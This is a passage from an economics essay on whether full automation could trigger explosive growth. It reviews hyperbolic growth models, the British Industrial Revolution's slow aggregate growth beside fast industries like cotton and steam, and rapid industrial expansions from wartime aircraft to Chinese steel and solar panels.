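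where t is the year. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960 and 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were really about 3 billion and 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives 27 billion, more than three times the true number. Population growth had peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that a hyperbola explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in world population from AD 1 to 1973. This is weaker evidence for hyperbolic growth than it seems, because any curve that stays low for centuries and then shoots up at the right time would also explain most of the variation. Hyperbolic growth also seems to have begun with a jump. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that the number of people added each year quadrupled around 1693, when population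 switched from a slower curve to a hyperbola.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason why population might follow a hyperbola. Suppose land is fixed and output is A·P^α, where P is population, A is technology and α is less than 1. If people have more children whenever income per head rises above subsistence, income per head always returns to that level. Population can then grow only as technology improves, and its growth rate is 1/(1 − α) times that of technology.

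Suppose also that each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, which everybody else can copy. Technology then improves at a rate cP, where c is a constant, and

(1/P) · dP/dt = cP/(1 − α)

In Kremer's model, the population growth rate is proportional to population, which gives the hyperbola with r = 2 from the first section. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He found that the growth rate rose with population to the power 1.03 or 1.22, depending on the specification, compared with the model's prediction of 1.

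The loop between output and population broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Extra output still paid for research, but it no longer produced more people. Before the twentieth century, labour was "accumulable" in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense, because extra output fed extra workers. Machines that could do people's jobs would make labour accumulable again, and copying them would take months instead of a generation. Kremer's model is therefore relevant to full automation in a way that his data are not.

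### Roodman's random shocks

Kremer's statistics treated random events as errors around a smooth curve, but a plague or an invention also changes the growth that follows. Roodman built these effects into his model of world product, Y:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY + random shocks

Here s is a constant that includes the share of output reinvested, and δ covers losses such as wear and forgotten skills. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. It equals r − 1 in the first section's formula, so any value above 0 can lead to explosive growth.

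Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from world product in 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047. The chance that a future never does so is about 1 in 10^69, but only if the equation is exactly right. With other selections of the data, the median date moves to 2041 or 2060. If the data stop in 2000, it is 2031 with his own series and 2022 with De Long's, a date that has already passed.

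To find where the model goes wrong, Roodman also fitted it to the data before each date and checked where the next real value fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the real values would be spread evenly across the simulated range. But world product in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four values since 1990 are all low. Ignoring the shocks, an explosion in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, but the average since 2000 was 3.7 per cent.

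Roodman's test suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break with the past, and that growth since then has been steadier than his equation allows. He doesn't take the equation's prediction of infinite output literally. When he added natural resources that production uses up to the model, the simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory assumes.

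Roodman thinks economists expect steady growth partly because their models assume it. The usual model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates and doesn't explain why. If output can increase every input, including technology, growth speeds up. Roodman's example starts with one unit of each input and one of output. Doubling every input raises output to 4, because having more people and machines doubles it and better technology doubles it again. Adding 4 more units to every input then raises each input from 2 to 6 and output to 36.

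### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel searched at length for evidence of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution and found very little. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000–400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Better archaeological evidence, such as radiocarbon dates, seems to him a slightly poor fit for hyperbolic growth. He agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a single transition explains this at least as well as a long trend.

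Early population figures can support only limited conclusions. McEvedy and Jones put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

With the original figure, growth speeds up after AD 1. If the true figure was 50 per cent higher, which is well within the 75 per cent margin of error, growth slows down instead.

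The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the longest reply to Garfinkel. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but pointed out that leaving them out also removes some of the evidence against continuous acceleration. He argued that a model with three exponentials should be considered less likely at the outset than a hyperbola with random shocks, because it has more adjustable numbers. It also fits badly after 1500, when the data are best and the growth rate rose for several centuries. He added that if the figures are guesses, the popular belief in two sudden revolutions is also a guess.

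Another commenter found jumps more plausible because historians can name specific causes for them. Christiano replied that with enough separate causes, the change becomes continuous again. He thought the best candidate for a real jump was the start of farming, when food people grew began to outweigh food they found.

Christiano's criticism of a plain sum of three exponentials is correct, and Hanson abandoned that model for the same reason. The CES version accounts for growth after 1500 by making the transition last four centuries. But a transition that slow is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration, so the two accounts differ less over the past 500 years than their names suggest.

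Garfinkel also tests a stricter claim than Roodman's, that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). Roodman estimates B at about 0.5, which would still produce an explosion. Poor early data weaken both claims, although Roodman's estimate changes little when he raises or lowers all the old figures together. That check doesn't cover separate errors at different dates, such as the one in the table.

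A third account combines jumps with slowing growth. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that the amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between these steps, the percentage growth rate therefore falls. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also find strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity grows by constant amounts. Their measure is the productivity of a given quantity of labour and capital, so it wouldn't capture growth that came from increasing the number of machines.

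### What two transitions can support

The economy has changed growth modes only twice, to farming and then to industry. If Hanson's speed-up ratios are exact and come from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting a third value from two gives a 95 per cent range for the next doubling time of an hour and a half to seven years. At the top of that range, growth would not accelerate at all. If animal brains count as an earlier mode, the range narrows to between four days and seven weeks. Most of the forecast's apparent precision therefore comes from including animal brains, which Hanson says are not directly comparable with world product.

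The dates are no more certain. In the CES version, Hanson assumed that industry would multiply world product by as much as hunting or farming had, which meant the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gave 2067 and 2075. All these calculations assume that another transition will happen, but two earlier transitions are not enough to establish that.

A doubling time of two weeks is near the limit of what Binder considers physically possible, since his solar designs could double in 9 to 23 days at best. Growth at that rate would last about four months, because energy use can double only eight or nine times before solar panels cover all the land.

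The record is more useful for judging how abruptly growth can change. AI Impacts describes a test, proposed by Christiano, of whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. No doubling in the list since AD 1 took less than a third as long as the one before. If world product went from doubling in about 20 years to doubling in four, as Binder estimates electricity output would after full automation, the change would be more abrupt than any in that list.

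Karnofsky argues that whether growth came in distinct modes or accelerated continuously matters little for the future, since both accounts allow another large rise in growth this century. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks growth of 2 or 3 per cent is a law of nature. But neither account gives much reason to expect the rise at a particular time, and if the Industrial Revolution was a one-off event, as Garfinkel thinks possible, the past gives no reason to expect another rise. The case for an industrial explosion then has to rest on what machines can do and how fast they can build more machines.

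## The British Industrial Revolution: fast industries in a slow economy

Britain is the best-documented case of an economy moving from very slow growth to sustained growth. Between the 1760s and the 1830s, inventors mechanised cotton spinning, ironmasters replaced charcoal with coke, and James Watt's improved steam engine began to power factories. A few industries grew several times faster than the rest. Total output grew much more slowly than those few industries, and since the 1980s economic historians have considerably lowered their estimates of its growth rate.

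### How the estimates fell

In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described the Industrial Revolution as a "take-off". He dated it to 1783–1802 and argued that investment rose then from about 5 per cent of national income to more than 10 per cent, with cotton and iron as the leading industries. The national accounts that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962 also implied rapid growth, with output per worker rising by 1.3 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830, or 47 per cent in all. In *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) puts the rise at 0.31 per cent a year, or 10 per cent in all.

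In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, at first working separately, lowered the estimates of British growth. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, later built annual figures from farm accounts, tax records and trade statistics, and their results were close to Crafts and Harley's. The table gives growth in per cent a year.

| Period | Industry (Crafts and Harley) | Industry (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) | GDP (Crafts and Harley) | GDP (Broadberry and van Leeuwen) |
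|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1760–1780 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| 1830–1870 | 3.06 | 3.01 | – | 2.40 |

By the newer figures, the doubling time of GDP fell from 110 years to 29, but this took more than a century. Population was growing faster too, so GDP per head rose by only 0.25 per cent a year between 1801 and 1830. Its growth did not pass 1 per cent a year until after 1830.

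The evidence does not support Rostow's jump in investment either. The capital stock grew by 1.2 per cent a year in 1770–1800, 1.7 per cent in 1800–1830 and 2.9 per cent in 1830–1860, so its growth accelerated most a generation after his take-off was supposed to be over. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, calls Rostow's account "profoundly misleading". Historians later found that industry had employed more people in the mid-eighteenth century than they had thought. Crafts therefore concluded that output per industrial worker must have grown somewhat faster than he and Harley had believed, though still more slowly than earlier writers claimed.

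### Why cotton made everything look faster

Much of the disagreement came from a mistake about weights. In 1955 Walther Hoffmann published an index of British industrial output, but his records covered only 56 per cent of industry. He filled the gap by scaling up the weight of every recorded industry in proportion. This nearly doubled the weights of cotton and iron, which were unrepresentative because they were growing far faster than the rest of industry.

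Suppose cotton and iron make up 10 per cent of industrial output and grow by 7 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. Industry as a whole grows by 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.6 per cent. Hoffmann's method raises the weight of cotton and iron to 10/56, or 18 per cent, and measured growth to 2.1 per cent. Harley and Crafts corrected this by scaling up only the other industries, assuming the missing trades were more like leather than cotton.

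A second error arose because Deane and Cole seem to have kept the 1801 weights in their textile index, although cotton later became much cheaper. By 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of the index but only about 40 per cent of the value added in textiles.

### Fast industries beside the total

Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose 23-fold and iron output 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew by between 40 and 200 per cent. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) reports estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and about two million in 1870. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives 160,000 for 1830. The last column below shows the average of Broadberry and van Leeuwen's GDP growth rates over each period.

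| | Period | Growth per year | GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1770–1815 | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Iron | 1770–1815 | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Coal use (England and Wales) | 1750–1800 | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Coal use (England and Wales) | 1800–1850 | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Steam power | 1800–1830 | about 5% | 1.7% |
| Steam power | 1830–1870 | 5% to 7% | 2.4% |

(The last steam figure is a range because engineers changed how they measured horsepower.)

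Cotton output doubled about every ten years for nearly half a century but added little to the growth of total output. The table illustrates why, using an economy in which cotton starts at 1 per cent of output and grows by 7 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 1 per cent. In the last two columns, the price of cotton also falls by 3 per cent a year relative to other goods.

| Year | Cotton output | Cotton's share, steady price | Total growth, steady price | Cotton's share, falling price | Total growth, falling price |
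|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 3% | 1.2% | 2% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 16 | 10% | 1.6% | 3% | 1.2% |
| 60 | 67 | 27% | 2.6% | 6% | 1.3% |

Sixty years of very rapid growth in one industry raise total growth by about a quarter of a percentage point if the price of its product falls. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making still employed only 13.4 per cent of British workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution.

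In the first section's formula for a fast sector in a slow economy, the total eventually grows as fast as the fast sector. British output never came near 7 per cent a year, partly because of falling prices and partly because cotton mills make cloth, which cannot be used to build more mills. The industries that could help to reproduce themselves, coal, iron and engineering, grew more slowly than cotton.

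### Coal, iron, engines and the tools to make them

Deep coal mines flood, and from the early eighteenth century Thomas Newcomen's engine pumped the water out. The engine wasted a huge amount of fuel, but fuel cost almost nothing at a coal mine. More pumping meant more coal, and coke made from coal could smelt iron for more engines.

For a long time, this loop had only one strong link, between steam engines and coal mines. Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*, finds that Newcomen engines came to dominate the draining of coal mines and were about as important as water power in draining metal mines. They were less common at iron furnaces, where they helped supply the blast of air, and very rare elsewhere until the last quarter of the eighteenth century.

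Better tools let industry make more of the equipment it needed to grow. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine that could bore a large cylinder accurately enough for Watt's engine, which lost steam if the piston fitted badly. Wilkinson bought one of the first engines that Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold, and used it to blow air into an iron-making furnace. Around 1800 Henry Maudslay built lathes in which an accurate screw guided the cutting tool. These lathes could cut other accurate screws, some of which went into new lathes.

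Toolmaking became an industry of its own in the United States after 1840. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg noticed that makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and later cars all needed the same few operations, such as turning, drilling, milling and grinding. A toolmaker who solved a problem for a gunmaker could therefore sell the solution to a sewing-machine maker. Toolmakers also used machine tools in their own workshops, so a better tool made the next ones cheaper to produce. Using machine tools to make machine tools was the closest nineteenth-century industry came to the self-copying machines of the earlier sections, though the tools still needed skilled machinists to run them.

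Even so, steam engines were only about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock in 1830, when they first matched water as a source of power. Crafts estimates that steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in 1800–1830, 0.20 points in 1830–1850 and 0.41 points in 1850–1870. Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) puts the 1850–1870 contribution at two-fifths of the growth in output per worker in that period. Steam therefore had its main effect 80 years or more after Watt patented his engine in 1769.

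### What slowed the loops

The main reason for steam's long delay was the amount of fuel the engines burned. Newcomen engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, Watt's engines 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5. (Crafts gives these figures per year, which must be a mistake.) High pressure required stronger boilers, which textile mills could not buy at a reasonable price until the 1840s, and engineers did not understand why it saved so much fuel until physicists worked out the theory of heat. Meanwhile, water wheels remained good value in many places.

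Tasks that machines could not yet do also slowed growth, as in weaving. After machines took over spinning, people still wove the yarn on hand looms for decades. The number of hand-loom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, though part of that was wartime inflation. As the power loom spread, pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 hand-loom weavers remained by 1850. It took engineers several decades to automate this next task in the same industry. In Binder's calculation for an economy that has automated 19 tasks in 20, they have a little over four years to automate the last one.

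Whether a machine was worth buying also depended on wages. Allen estimates that a spinning jenny, an early hand-powered spinning machine, earned its owner 38 per cent a year in England in the 1770s and only 2.5 per cent in France, where labour was cheaper. In India it would have lost money. This plausibly explains why mechanisation began in Britain, but not why it began when it did. Crafts points out that English wages would have made the jenny profitable from about 1650, more than a century before it was invented.

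Demand limited the cotton industry, and exports eased that limit. By 1851 Britain sold a quarter of its industrial output abroad. But the price of its exports relative to its imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840, so it had to export 80 per cent more to buy the same quantity of imports.

Transport seems to have mattered less. The first major steam railway opened only in 1830, but canals had already made it possible for Birmingham and Manchester to become large industrial centres. Railways did absorb a great deal of capital, and by 1855 they were worth 30 per cent of a year's GDP.

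### When productivity began to grow

Output can grow simply because there are more people, so economists also ask when a given number of workers began to produce more. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, answer this for England from 1250 to 1870 using mainly wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for such a long period. In its simplest form, their method uses the equation

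w = c + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity and c a constant. The number α measures how much an extra worker lowers wages when the amount of land is fixed. If productivity stays the same, wages and population move up and down a single sloping line. If productivity rises, the whole line shifts upwards.

The Black Death of 1348 makes it possible to measure the slope, because it killed a large part of the workforce for reasons unrelated to the economy. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They estimate an α of 0.70, which means halving the population would raise wages by 62 per cent.

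England's population roughly halved between 1300 and 1450 and then recovered, while wages rose and then fell back. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Until then, wages had fallen as population grew, but afterward the two began to rise together.

The full model adds capital and lets population respond to wages. It gives productivity growth of zero before 1600, 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. The most likely starting date is 1600, but this is far from certain. In the simple version, the chance that growth began before 1680 is 73 per cent.

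Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, in *British economic growth, 1300-1850*, find that English income per head was already growing by an average of 0.19 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because when plague killed a third of the population, the survivors had more land each, so income per head could rise even without better farming.

### How land lost its importance

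Before steam, people and animals did nearly all mechanical work. Growing their food took land, and so did growing firewood. The historian E. A. Wrigley compiled figures for the energy that England and Wales used, in petajoules (a petajoule is roughly the energy in 35,000 tonnes of coal).

| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and draught animals | 36 | 60 | 63 | 76 | 118 |
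| Firewood | 22 | 23 | 23 | 19 | 2 |
| Wind and water | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |

To capture this change, Bouscasse and colleagues let the exponents in their production formula vary after 1760. They infer from how little rents rose that the exponent on land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. When the exponent can fall, productivity growth of 5 per cent a decade after 1800 is enough to explain the wages, compared with 16 per cent when it is fixed. On this estimate, most of what had looked like faster technical progress came from the economy becoming less constrained by a shortage of land.

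Their exponents for land are probably too high, however. In a formula of this type, an input's exponent is also its share of income, so theirs imply that landowners received more than half of English income before 1760 and workers less than a quarter. Crafts's figures for 1770 are 22 per cent for land and 61 per cent for labour. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the land share would be lower if workers were a poor substitute for land. With the value they suggest for the ease of substitution, it falls to about 36 per cent, which is still above Crafts's figure. They also hold land's exponent constant until the 1760s, because their data on rents and capital start then. Yet coal use rose twelvefold between 1560 and 1700, so land may have begun to lose importance much earlier.

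### Does labour resemble land?

If coal could free the economy from dependence on land, AI and robots might free it from dependence on labour. The table, from Crafts, shows each group's percentage share of national income over time.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Labour | Land | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 |
| 1780 | 104 | 56.8 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 1790 | 104 | 57.1 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
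| 1800 | 114 | 55.8 | 18.3 | 25.9 |
| 1810 | 119 | 56.4 | 16.3 | 27.3 |
| 1820 | 116 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 25.2 |
| 1830 | 125 | 60.7 | 15.1 | 24.2 |
| 1840 | 144 | 59.2 | 12.5 | 28.3 |
| 1850 | 154 | 65.3 | 10.5 | 24.2 |
| 1860 | 164 | 60.2 | 8.5 | 31.3 |

Land's share fell by more than half and owners of capital gained what landowners lost. That part of the parallel holds.

Labour's share hardly changed over the whole period. Allen earlier estimated that it fell to 44 per cent by 1860, but Crafts argues that he used the wrong price index, because workers' living costs and the price of what they produced moved differently. Machines displaced particular groups, such as the hand-loom weavers, but the economy still needed about as much labour for each pound of output, partly because new kinds of work appeared. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6 per cent in 1798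 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. The Industrial Revolution is therefore not an example of an economy that stopped depending on labour.

It also shows that escaping one limit need not cause explosive growth. Once land mattered less, growth depended on how fast the workforce, the capital stock and technology could increase. From 1830 to 1860, GDP grew by 2.3 per cent a year, of which more capital contributed 0.9 percentage points, more workers 0.8 and higher productivity 0.6. Full automation would remove a much larger limit, because labour earned 60 per cent of income, while land earned at most 22 per cent in the table.

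Land would then matter again. If machines replaced labour in the 1860 formula, capital's exponent would rise to 0.71 and land's would stay at 0.29. Ten times as many machines would produce about five times as much. If land's exponent were instead 0.085, its measured share of income in 1860, they would produce about eight times as much.

Britain also escaped the limits of its own land partly by using land in other countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. It imported much of its food and all its raw cotton, and enslaved people in the American South grew most of that cotton.

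### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo saw

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith noted that manufacturers gathered in coal districts, and he told the story of a boy who tied a string to a steam engine's valve so that it would open and close by itself, leaving him free to play. Yet Smith expected every country to reach a limit set by its soil, climate and position, after which wages and profits would be low. He also reported that Britain's population was not expected to double in less than 500 years, but England's more than tripled between 1740 and 1860.

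Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always press against the supply of food. In 1817, David Ricardo worked out the consequences for incomes. As population grew, farmers would have to use worse land, food would cost more, landowners would take a growing share, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest. He thought better machinery could interrupt this process but not end it.

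Malthus described the past quite well. Bouscasse and colleagues find that before 1600 higher wages did raise population growth, as he argued, but only slightly. Ricardo predicted that landowners' share of income would rise and the rate of profit would fall, and he was wrong about both. Between 1800 and 1860 landowners' share fell by half, and the rate of profit rose from about 15 per cent to 17.

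It is hard to blame either of them, because the change barely showed in the economy as a whole. Output per worker was the same in 1790 as in 1780, and lower in 1820 than in 1810. They could have visited a cotton mill, but nobody had national accounts then, and even today's figures would have shown Ricardo a decline over the 1810s.

Wrigley thought all three had reasoned correctly about what he called an organic economy, one that gets nearly all its energy from plants. They missed that coal was a store of energy from outside that economy. Coal had long supplied heat, and the steam engine could turn that heat into motion, so neither heat nor motion depended any longer on the year's harvest.

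His critics doubt that steam mattered so much so early. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that replacing every steam engine in Britain in 1800 with water or wind power would have cost only 0.2 per cent of national income. Using the same approach, Crafts put the later gains from steam at 0.3 per cent of GDP for 1830–1850 and 1.2 per cent for 1850–1870.

Bottomley replies that these calculations rely on poor records and assume that water or wind could always have replaced steam. For example, the official survey of factories in 1870 listed 630 silk workers in Suffolk, while the census a few months later found 1,708. He counted the engines in Suffolk and found much more steam power than earlier estimates implied, as well as some processes that only steam could have driven.

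The critics are convincing about 1800, when there were few engines to replace. Their method is less suited to 1850, and it covers only engines, while Wrigley's argument is about all uses of coal. Matching the energy in the coal that England and Wales burned in 1850 would have required every hectare of England to yield about 130 gigajoules of firewood a year, more than ordinary woodland produces.

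In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to his book conceding that machinery could harm workers as a class, which he had previously denied. He was right about the hand-loom weavers, but labour's overall share of national income was slightly higher in 1830 than in 1820.

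## How fast industry has expanded since 1940

Cotton, the fastest-growing large industry of the Industrial Revolution, doubled its output about every ten years. Since 1940, several industries have doubled their output in less than a year, though none kept this up for long.

### Planes, tanks and ships

In May 1940, as German armies advanced into France, President Roosevelt told Congress that the country should be able to build at least 50,000 planes a year. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the United States didn't have the capacity to build so many. According to Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023), American factories built about twice that number in 1944. Aircraft manufacturing had become the country's largest industry, and aircraft orders peaked at a tenth of pre-war GDP.

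Some other war industries grew even faster. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares annual growth in output before and after a sudden jump in demand. The table converts its figures into doubling times.

| Product | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 3.1 years | 8 months |
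| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost no growth | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | almost no growth | 16 months |

Synthetic rubber grew fastest partly because it started from almost nothing. Even with massive government funding, the industry took four years to build.

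Merchant shipbuilding also started from a low level, since American yards had built few cargo ships in the 1930s. In 1942 they delivered more than 500 Liberty ships, which had a simple standard design, and in 1943 they delivered over twice as many. The time to build one fell from about eight months to about six weeks. Ilzetzki cites later research showing that extra equipment explains a large part of the yards' rise in productivity, though many writers attribute the faster building to practice.

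The workers came from other industries, from unemployment and from outside the labour force, including millions of women. The government paid for much of the new plant, and car makers converted their factories to military production. Growth ended when the orders stopped. Government purchases rose from 9 per cent of GDP to 44 per cent by 1945, then fell to 16 per cent by 1948.

American GDP grew much more slowly than the country's war industries. It rose 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, the fastest growth in the modern national accounts but well below the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth.

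### Plants that ran out of room

The United States was close to full employment by the end of 1941, so aircraft plants couldn't expand just by hiring the unemployed. After January 1942, their floor space and hours of work both rose about 2.5-fold, while the number of planes they built rose 3.5-fold. Ilzetzki estimates that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rose by 35 per cent measured by the number of planes, and by about 250 per cent measured by their total weight. The second figure is higher because later planes were much bigger.

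It is hard to tell whether the orders caused this increase, because the government preferred to buy from plants that were already efficient. The busiest plants would have been the most productive anyway. Ilzetzki addresses this problem by using changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, orders rose at bomber plants in general, however efficient each one was. He therefore predicts each production line's orders from how many planes of the same type all the other plants produced that month.

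When orders for planes rose by 1 per cent, output per hour rose by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gain was 60 per cent larger in plants that had been using their equipment for more of the week than the median plant. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". Before the war, workers had built planes almost by hand to each buyer's specifications. Plants under pressure seem to have been more likely to switch to assembly lines, though he calls the evidence suggestive. These plants also sent about a tenth of their work to subcontractors within six months of a jump in orders, and kept absenteeism down better than other plants.

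So a shortage of capacity can lead firms to find ways around it. But some of the improvement could happen only once, because aircraft makers could copy the assembly lines that car makers had used for decades. An industry that already uses the best known methods would have less to gain.

Two of Ilzetzki's other measurements are relevant to Binder's estimates. New floor space came into use about nine months after a plant paid for it, which is between the half-year and one-year lags in Binder's model of the transition. The aircraft plants also stood idle for much of the week. Even in wartime they left night shifts unfilled, which robots could work. If full use means running day and night with as many workers as on the Monday morning shift, the median plant reached only 52 per cent of full use at the peak in late 1942, compared with about 35 per cent in peacetime.

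### Chinese steel

China made about 130 million tonnes of steel in 2000, 355 million in 2005 and 1,065 million in 2020, when it produced more than half the world's total. The doubling time for output averaged about three and a half years from 2000 to 2005 and about six and a half years over the whole period.

Steel is a better comparison for an industrial explosion than aircraft because it goes into machines, power plants and factories, including new steel mills. Steel production also grew more slowly, as expected of an industry that needs so much capital. In China, workers moved from farms to cities, and very high domestic savings funded the expansion. Most of the iron ore came from abroad, with imports passing a billion tonnes a year.

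Growth ended mainly because of demand. China's housing boom collapsed after 2020, the government limited steel production, and output has since fallen.

For much of this period, China invested more than 40 per cent of its GDP. By the estimates in the section on the transition, a fully automated economy that invested this much could grow by 30 per cent a year. China's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year at its best, because its machines still needed workers and much of the investment went into housing. Its record shows that a large country can sustain this rate of investment for many years, at least while living standards are rising quickly.

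### Solar panels

Solar manufacturing has grown quickly for much longer than the war industries did. The world's factories made about 0.3 gigawatts of solar cells in 2000, over 20 in 2010 and more than 600 in 2024. Output doubled roughly every 20 months in the first decade and every three years after that. European subsidies created much of the early demand, and Chinese companies built most of the factories with help from banks and local governments.

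By 2024, factories could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, far more than customers were buying. Prices fell below the cost of production for many companies, and in 2025 the Chinese government began pressing them to cut back. The expansion stopped without any shortage of materials or labour, because companies had built more than they could sell at a profit. Binder's planner never faces that risk.

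Solar power also comes closer than any other large industry to being able to supply its own energy. If the world's solar capacity doubles every three years, it grows at a rate of 0.23 a year. Binder's energy payback time for today's solar farms is 1.6 years, so building new ones at that pace takes 0.23 × 1.6, or 37 per cent, of the energy the existing ones generate. The industry could just about have grown this fast on its own electricity, but in practice its factories got much of their power from coal.

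### Borrowed workers and materials

All these industries grew by drawing on a larger economy. Aircraft plants bought aluminium, machine tools and electricity from industries that were growing much more slowly, and hired workers whom other employers had trained. The planes they built were not used to make more planes. In an industrial explosion, the machines would have to supply all these inputs themselves, so mines, mills and power stations would have to grow as fast as the robot factories.

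An industry that relies on the rest of the economy can keep doubling only until it accounts for all output. If it starts with a share s of total output and the total stays the same, it can double at most log₂(1/s) times. That is about ten times from a share of 0.1 per cent, but only about three from 10 per cent, the share that aircraft orders reached. Doubling every eight months from that share, the aircraft industry would have taken up all American output in a little over two years.

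The wartime cases are therefore good evidence about the transition, when an autonomous sector, like the wartime industries, would be small and take its supplies from outside. They show that governments and companies can build factories, train workers and change production methods fast enough to double output in under a year. They also suggest that a determined government could supply such a sector with more than the 13 per cent of GDP that Binder treats as a rough upper limit, since the US government directed 44 per cent of GDP to its own purposes. Much of that went on soldiers and weapons, but many of the weapons came from converted consumer-goods factories.

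The growth of whole economies is a better guide than the growth of single industries to how fast manufacturing could expand once it had to supply itself. The fastest cases here are about 19 per cent a year in wartime America and 10 per cent in China. Both economies depended on human workers, so neither rate is a limit for an economy that doesn't.

### The slow start of most technologies

War industries mostly expanded production of things that engineers already knew how to build. But new technologies usually spend years in small markets first. Bento (2013) calls this the formative phase in *New Evidence in Technology Scaling Dynamics*, a study for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Companies build many small units, find the faults and learn what customers want. Then they usually build larger units, and finally mass-produce them.

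Bento fits an S-curve to the total built since each technology began, and treats the formative phase as over once companies have made 10 per cent of all the units they will ever make. Under the S-curve formula from the first section, a technology takes 4.4/k years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling, where k is its early growth rate. The last column gives the early doubling time calculated from this formula.

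| Technology and first market | Formative phase | Units built by then | From 10% to 90% of final capacity | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary steam engines, Britain and US | 150 years | 158,000 | 61 years | 10 years |
| Cars, US | 40 years | 57 million | 67 years | 11 years |
| Coal power, OECD | 40 years | 386 | 33 years | 5 years |
| Nuclear power, OECD | 10–20 years | 41 | 20 years | 3 years |
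| Mobile phones, Nordic countries and Japan | 22 years | 872 million | 17 years | 2.7 years |
| Wind power, Denmark | 15 years or more | 769 | 11 years | 1.7 years |
| Electric bicycles, China | 8 years | 17 million | 8 years | 1.3 years |

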